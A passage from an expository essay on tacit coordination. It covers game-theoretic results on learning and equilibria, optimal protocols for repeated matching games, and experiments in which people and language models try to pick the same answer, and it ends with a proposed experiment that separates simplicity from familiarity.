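The 2016 paper concentrated on players who do not know what game they are playing. For them, a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee that play approaches an ε-equilibrium. In one example, two players with dogmatic priors repeat Matching Pennies forever. One cycles through heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Either could win every round by adapting to the other's pattern, but their priors deter them from trying. Players do approach an ε-equilibrium if they explore through *Thompson sampling*, which means randomly drawing one hypothesis from their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true.

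Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues completed the solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They point out that the earlier paper had not correctly stated and proved the answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They supply that proof and extend reflective oracles to games with more than two actions.

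Even so, these theorems do little to help two strangers match. All the players must use the same oracle, which in the words of Wyeth and colleagues "selects a commonly-known fixed point" of their beliefs about each other. Suppose each player asks the oracle which lever the other will pull, and pulls that one. If the oracle answers "Left" to both, it is correct, because both then pull Left, but "Right" would have been just as correct. If one player used an oracle that answers "Left" and the other used one that answers "Right", they would pull different levers. The shared oracle takes the place of the shared reference machine in premise (2), and it is just as arbitrary.

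Players can also reach an equilibrium without matching. Two players who keep choosing uniformly at random among ten levers are in equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but they match only one time in ten. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who use Thompson sampling may end up defecting for ever because that is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

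### Keeping one's lever or moving to the partner's

Players who want to match don't need to predict each other. In Haller and Crawford's examples, the players randomise until they match and then treat the match as a precedent. In the simplest version, each player picks a lever at random in each round until both pick the same one, and both repeat that lever afterwards. With n levers, the first match takes n rounds on average.

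A small change makes this much faster. After the first mismatch, each player tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the lever she first pulled or move to the one her partner first pulled. They match if exactly one of them moves, which happens half the time, so they need two more rounds on average. Including the first round, the expected time until a match is

(1/n) × 1 + (1 − 1/n) × 3 = 3 − 2/n.

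This is 2.8 rounds with ten levers and less than three with any number of levers. The table gives the average number of matches with ten levers if the players repeat their first match until the game ends.

| Rounds in the game | Picking among all levers until a match | Keeping or moving after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 991 | 998.2 |

The method also works for the strangers who write positive whole numbers, provided they see each other's answers and can try again. Each can write any number in the first round, without needing to measure how simple it is. In every later round, they each toss a coin to choose between those first two numbers. They will match within three rounds on average.

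Suppose the players choose by simplicity in the first round, match with probability c, and otherwise keep or move until they succeed. They then need 3 − 2c rounds on average. With ten levers, agreeing perfectly on the simplest one would save them only 1.8 rounds on average compared with picking at random in the first round. That saving is negligible in a thousand-round game, but in a one-round game the same agreement would raise their chance of winning from 10% to 100%.

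A player who tosses coins in this way has an even chance of matching any partner who stays with the same two levers, including one who never moves. Her tosses must be independent of his. Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this method *wait-or-move* in *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020). They point out that two computers with the same pseudorandom number generator might always move in the same rounds and so never match. For the same reason, exact copies of a reasoner cannot rely on tossing coins, although any fixed rule they share would let them match.

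### The fastest ways to match

Kuusisto and Rönnholm find the fastest possible methods for players who remember every round but share no names for the levers. Which method is fastest depends on the number of levers and on whether the players care about the average time or the worst case.

| Levers | Shortest average time in rounds | Method with the shortest average | Shortest guaranteed time in rounds |
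|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1.67 | Untouched levers | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | Infinitely many | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2.33 | Untouched levers | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2.71 | Wait-or-move | 4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |

In the method of untouched levers, which Kuusisto and Rönnholm call *loop avoidance*, both players choose only among levers that nobody has pulled. Each mismatch uses up two levers, so if the number of levers is odd, the players either match along the way or both choose the last one. With five levers, their chances of matching are 1/5 in the first round, 1/3 in the second and 1 in the third. With an even number of levers, no method can guarantee a match, because the players may always happen to make equivalent choices on opposite sides, which uses up the untouched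 levers in pairs.

Wait-or-move also does well in other games. It takes fewer than three rounds on average in every two-player win-or-lose game, even when some choices win against several of the partner's choices. The pure matching game is the hardest game of its size, except when there are three choices.

Haller and Crawford had already found the best methods for two and three levers and observed that a version of wait-or-move is best for six, though in a setting where payoffs accumulate. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that the fastest method on average is unique for every number of levers except four. Uniqueness matters because players can fail to coordinate if they use different optimal methods. Kuusisto and Rönnholm call the choice between such methods a "meta-coordination problem" and argue that uniqueness solves it, since rational players should adopt the only optimal method. They agree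 with Goyal and Janssen that players need a convention when several methods are equally good.

Uniqueness helps only if the players also agree on what they are optimising. With seven levers, wait-or-move takes 2.71 rounds on average and choosing untouched levers takes 3, but choosing untouched levers guarantees a match by the fourth round. If one player cares about the average and the other about the worst case, a mismatch in the first round makes another certain in the second, because one returns to a used lever and the other tries a new one. The better choice also depends on the length of the game. With five levers, the two used levers are better if only one round is left after a mismatch. If the game continues until the players match, the untouched levers are better, because a second mismatch would leave a single lever for both to take. Even with a unique method for reaching a match, players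 with two levers must still decide whether to repeat or switch afterwards, as in the two-stage lever game.

With four levers, players who have mismatched once still face a tie between the used pair and the untouched pair, even if they can keep playing until they match. Suppose each player chooses a used lever with probability p. If both choose from the same pair, they match half the time and otherwise need two more rounds on average, for an expected total of 2 rounds. If they choose from different pairs, they always mismatch, but the history of play is then asymmetric enough for them to match in the next round, also for a total of 2. The expected time is therefore 2 rounds whatever p is, so every value of p is optimal.

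The lopsided record helps only if both players read it in the same way. Suppose she pulled levers A and then B, while he pulled B and then C. Without using any names, they can now tell all four levers apart:

- A is the lever that somebody pulled only in the first round.
- B is the lever that both of them have pulled.
- C is the lever that somebody pulled only in the second round.
- D is the lever that nobody has pulled.

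In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) note of a similar example with five levers that it may not be obvious which of the distinguishable levers to choose, so the players may need a convention. The players could choose the lever with the simplest description, but B and D both have short descriptions, so they again need a common way to measure length. If they choose different levers this time, they lose a round and can try again.

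## What people and language models converge on

Players who get only one choice have to rely on what they already share to coordinate. Experimenters have recorded the answers of both people and language models in such games, so we can check whether the answers they converge on are the simplest.

### Picking an answer and matching one

In 1994, the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden compared people who only had to pick an answer with people who had to match a partner. If the second group agrees more often, its members are doing more than naming their own favourites. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* adapts this design to twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, so there is no list of options whose order could guide the players. It also adds a third group whose members win only if their answers differ.

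The experiment used 301 U.S. residents, each assigned to one group, and 16 language models. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions. The table shows how often two randomly drawn answers to the same question agreed.

| Who is paired | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
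| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

People agreed more than twice as often when they were rewarded for matching. Models agreed more than people in every condition, even when agreeing lost them the reward. When the goal was to differ, models chose Q for 33 per cent of letters, September for 30 per cent of months and teal for 27 per cent of colours. They were probably all following a rule like "choose something obscure", which led them to the same answers. Q is hardly the simplest letter, so models can converge strongly on an option that isn't the simplest.

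Some models matched their copies mostly because they tend to give the same answer whatever the instructions. Gemma 3 27B matched its copies 92 or 93 per cent of the time under all three sets of instructions. Three other models matched their copies slightly less often when matching was rewarded than when it wasn't.

The two sets of instructions with a reward also told the models to think thoroughly, but the instructions for plain picking did not, so part of the rise from 58 to 72 per cent may come from extra thinking. The gap between 72 and 27 per cent does not have this problem, because those instructions differ only in which result wins.

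### Simple answers and familiar ones

Three of the twelve questions have an answer that follows from a very short rule. "Take the first" gives A for letters and January for months, and "take the smallest" gives 1 for positive whole numbers. The table shows how often players gave these answers when only picking and when trying to match.

| Answer | People, picking | People, matching | Models, picking | Models, matching |
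|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 73% | 27% | 46% |
| January | 10.5% | 29% | 23% | 51% |
| 1 | 9% | 22% | 6% | 79% |

All three answers became more common in both groups when matching was rewarded. The clearest case is the number 1. When the models picked a number with no reward for matching, 7 was their most common choice and 1 was only fourth, so they did not just repeat their usual pick when they had to match.

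Each of these answers also had a strong rival. People trying to match wrote 2 more often than 1, by 33 per cent to 22, and 2 was also the most common choice when people picked without trying to match. People trying to match named November more often than January, probably because the experiment took place on 24 November. Models named E slightly more often than A, and each letter is simplest in some reasonable code. A code designed to compress English would give E the shortest codeword because E is the most common letter in English text, while a code that counts through the alphabet would give the shortest codeword to A.

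Most of the other popular answers are familiar rather than simple. People trying to match a partner's answer named Ford, New York and Michael Jordan, while models named Toyota, Paris and LeBron James. Nothing suggests that a Ford has a shorter description than a Toyota, but it is a natural choice for Americans who expect an American partner. People choose heads when they have to match on a coin. Heads is no simpler than tails, but it comes first in the English phrase "heads or tails". Schelling's respondents likewise chose a familiar landmark, Grand Central Station.

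On nine of the twelve questions, people's most popular answer was the same when matching as when picking. For the models, this was true on six. People therefore seem to match mainly by converging on answers that were already popular, while models change their answers more.

People and models shared only four favourite answers when trying to match: blue, rose, pizza and honesty. A mixed pair can therefore do worse than a pair from either group. Counting only the five most common letters in each group, two people match 54 per cent of the time, two answers from the pool of models 47 per cent, and a person and a model 37 per cent. For colours, where both groups favour blue, a mixed pair does better than two people. The models' task was to match another model, so their answers might have been different if the task had been to match a person.

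### Choosing from a list

In 2010, Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden published experiments, run in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which people chose from lists of options. The experiments used fourteen questions in each city and three tasks: picking an option, guessing a partner's pick, and trying to match a partner who was also trying to match. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reports their results using a normalised coordination index, which is the chance of matching multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and players who always match on a list of five score 5.

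| City | Picking | Guessing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In Amsterdam, guessing the partner's favourite helped little, but trying to match helped a lot. This suggests people there looked for a rule both partners could follow, as Schelling recommended. In Nottingham, most of the improvement came with guessing, so people may have relied on what they expected others to like.

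In two of the Nottingham questions, a simple rule and familiarity favoured different answers, and people trying to match mostly chose the familiar one. One list contained Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Ontario is the only one outside the United States, so choosing "the odd one out" selects it without any knowledge of the partner's tastes, but most people chose Florida. In the other list, four options were prizes and the fifth, the odd one out, was to win nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money, with an index of 4.33, meaning they matched about 87 per cent of the time.

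When people guessed a partner's choice from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, they mostly chose 2000, which is a round number and begins a new millennium. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. Both years can be singled out in a few words, so players need to know which distinction their partner will notice.

### Short rules that fail

The same paper tested more than 20 models on these questions. Its main comparison pooled seven open-weight models, and people did better than this pool at guessing and matching in Nottingham. It also tested newer closed models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but focused on models that show their full reasoning.

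More reasoning did not clearly help. At higher settings, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list. The experimenters had shuffled the lists, so this rule did not help it match a partner who saw a different order. With five options and independent shuffles, two players who both choose the first item match one time in five, the same rate as choosing at random.

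The test itself may still have rewarded this habit, because it used only three orders for each question. If every run used the same three random orders of five options, two runs would have the same order a third of the time. A model that always took the first item would then match itself with an average probability of

1/3 + (2/3) × (1/5) ≈ 0.47,

which is an index of 2.3. That is higher than the human average in Nottingham, so a good score doesn't prove that a model found an option that would stand out to a stranger.

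Three more prompts included hints to test whether they helped. The first recommended the option most different from the rest. The second listed four properties that can make an option stand out (being unique, extreme, central, or the only one without some property) and the order in which to apply them. The third told the models that they and their human partner were from the same city. The table shows the index for the matching task, with answers pooled within each model family.

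| Prompt | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Most different option | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Four properties in order | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Same city | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The second hint is close to a shared tie-breaking rule, but it lowered the score in three of the four columns. A rule stated in words doesn't specify which features of an option count as properties, so models can follow the same rule and still reach different answers. This is a practical version of the difficulty with premise (2), that the players measure description the same way.

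Mentioning the city raised all four scores. With this prompt, models chose Saturday night from a list of times in nearly every run, as people tend to do. But the prompt also changed the partner from another model to a person, so culture may not explain the whole gain. The prompt could also lead a model to overthink the choice. GPT-oss-120B at its highest reasoning setting often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

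Simple rules worked better in a game that supplied a shared map. In the *Bargaining Table*, two players see discs on a nine-by-nine board, and each must say who gets each disc. If they agree about a disc, the player they chose receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The rule "give each disc to the nearest player" doesn't depend on names or culture. When one player followed this rule and the other player's choices came from human data, the pair earned 65.6 points, compared with 51.5 for two people. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a player using the rule. But the game also rewards generosity, so the scores don't measure only coordination.

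### Shared training as a shared machine

One explanation for the models' success is that companies train them on similar text. The training would then act as a shared reference machine by making the same answers easy to produce. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* reports several results that fit this explanation. Copies of one model match more often than different models do, and pairs that give similar answers when simply picking also tend to match more often when they are rewarded for matching. Different models matched less often when they were assigned different human personas, which varied in traits such as age and occupation.

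But a shared stock of likely answers does not explain the choice of 1. If we measure an answer's description length as −log₂ of how often the models give it when picking, the number 7 takes 1.4 bits and 1 takes 4.1, so players who chose the shortest description would write 7. The models that wrote 1 must have shared something else, such as a belief about what players choose when they want to match. Their training text probably includes discussions of Schelling's experiments, where 1 is the standard answer.

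The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Another model, which classified the reasoning without knowing the instructions, found that models trying to match mostly discussed what would stand out to others or which answer was uniquely focal. This gives some support to premise (5), that each player expects the other to reason in the same way. But telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised the matching rate by only 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

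Shared training also leaves some conventions unsettled. In the game with a cat, a dog and a light, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 treated opposite codes as natural, although both were presumably trained on a great deal of the same text.

### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Another explanation is that neural networks are biased toward simplicity, whatever text they learn from. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025) studied small networks that take seven bits as input and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions. They set the networks' weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. To score each function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a standard method for shortening files.

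The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on half the inputs, those with a strong bias toward simple functions predicted the other half well if the target function was simple. Increasing the spread of the initial weights weakened this bias in one type of network, and those networks did worse on simple targets. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) report a related tendency during training in networks whose weights take only two values.

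A bias of this kind makes it far more likely that two networks agree by chance. As an idealised case, suppose there are 2^K functions of each complexity K from 0 to 127, and a random network is equally likely to have any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this for their strongly biased networks. Each function of complexity K then has probability 2^(−K)/128, and the chance that two random networks compute the same function is

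Σ 2^K × (2^(−K)/128)² ≈ 2/128² = 1/8,192.

Without the bias, the chance would be 1 in 2^128. Two players could do better still by choosing the most probable function, but they would have to choose between "always 0" and "always 1". These are equally simple, and they are equally probable if the weights in the last layer are as likely to be positive as negative, since reversing those signs swaps the answers.

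The preference also applies to functions, not to the names of answers. "Always answer 7" is about as simple a function as "always answer 1". The experiments on random networks therefore don't establish a preference for small numbers, which would need a further argument.

Sterkenburg objects to treating such results as evidence for a universal simplicity prior. Every method of prediction corresponds to some code in which likely outcomes have short codewords, so every method favours what is simple in its own code. On this view, a player who writes Ford is also choosing the shortest description, in a code that reflects life in America. The match between random networks and a standard compression method is still informative, because experimenters can specify that method in advance. It shows which bias these networks have, but Sterkenburg regards it only as a starting point for asking when that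 bias is appropriate.

### The easiest convention to learn

A third proposal replaces description length with ease of learning. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that an equilibrium is focal for a population of agents if it is the one they learn most easily. This might be the first one they find by trial and error.

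The evidence comes from *Clean Up*, a video game for groups of five. Players earn points by collecting apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. A group can share the cleaning by taking turns or by dividing the river into territories. When players could recognise each other and see who had cleaned, both people and trained agents relied more on turn-taking and less on territories than when they were anonymous.

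Hughes and colleagues explain this by what a learner is likely to experience. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river soon finds fewer apples, so she learns when to take over. But agents that move at random almost never stay in five separate territories long enough to discover that this works. A rule such as "stay in your own part of the river" can therefore be short but hard to learn.

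This proposal has the advantage that experimenters can measure how long a population takes to learn each convention. Hughes and colleagues did not measure this, and they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Their agents also received an extra penalty for cleaning less than the group average, and a smaller one for cleaning more, so they were not neutral learners.

Ease of learning is also relative to the learners, much as description length is relative to a machine. People bring habits from other video games, while the agents started from random behaviour. Ease of learning doesn't always favour one convention, either. In the two-stage lever game, training led to "repeat" and "switch" almost equally often, so neither was noticeably easier to learn.

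### An experiment with invented symbols

In all the questions so far, the simple answers are also familiar. Everyone who knows that 1 is the smallest positive whole number has also seen that number many times. An experiment could separate simplicity from familiarity by using invented symbols.

The experimenter would define a small drawing language, with commands such as "draw a line", "repeat" and "mirror". Every program in it would stop, so a computer could find the shortest program for each symbol by trying every program. Before the game, players would do a memory task in which some symbols appear twenty times and others once. This would let the experimenter set familiarity separately from description length.

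Each player would see eight symbols in an independently shuffled order and try to choose the same one as a partner. A symbol can stand out just because it differs from the rest, so the experiment would need several kinds of list.

| List of eight symbols | Choosing the simplest | Choosing the most familiar | Choosing the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple and new, six complex and new, one complex and familiar | The simple one | The familiar one | Either of these |
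| Seven equally simple, one complex, all new | Seven-way tie | Eight-way tie | The complex one |
| Seven familiar, one new, all equally complex | Eight-way tie | Seven-way tie | The new one |

On the second list, players who look for the simplest symbol and pick at random among the seven match one time in seven, while players who look for the odd one out always match. A separate group would pick a symbol without trying to match anyone, as in the 1994 design, to show which symbols people like.

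A second stage could test whether players need a shared language. Half the players would learn a language in which "mirror" is a short command and "repeat" takes a long program, and the other half would learn the reverse. The experimenter would choose symbols whose order by description length in one language is reversed in the other. If description length in the learned language guides people's choices, partners who learned the same language should match more often than partners who learned different ones. If people instead share a sense of simplicity that a short lesson can't change, both kinds of pair should match equally often.

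The same design would work for neural networks, preferably ones the experimenter trains from scratch so that she can control how often each symbol appears in training. She couldn't do this with a commercial model already trained on much of the internet.
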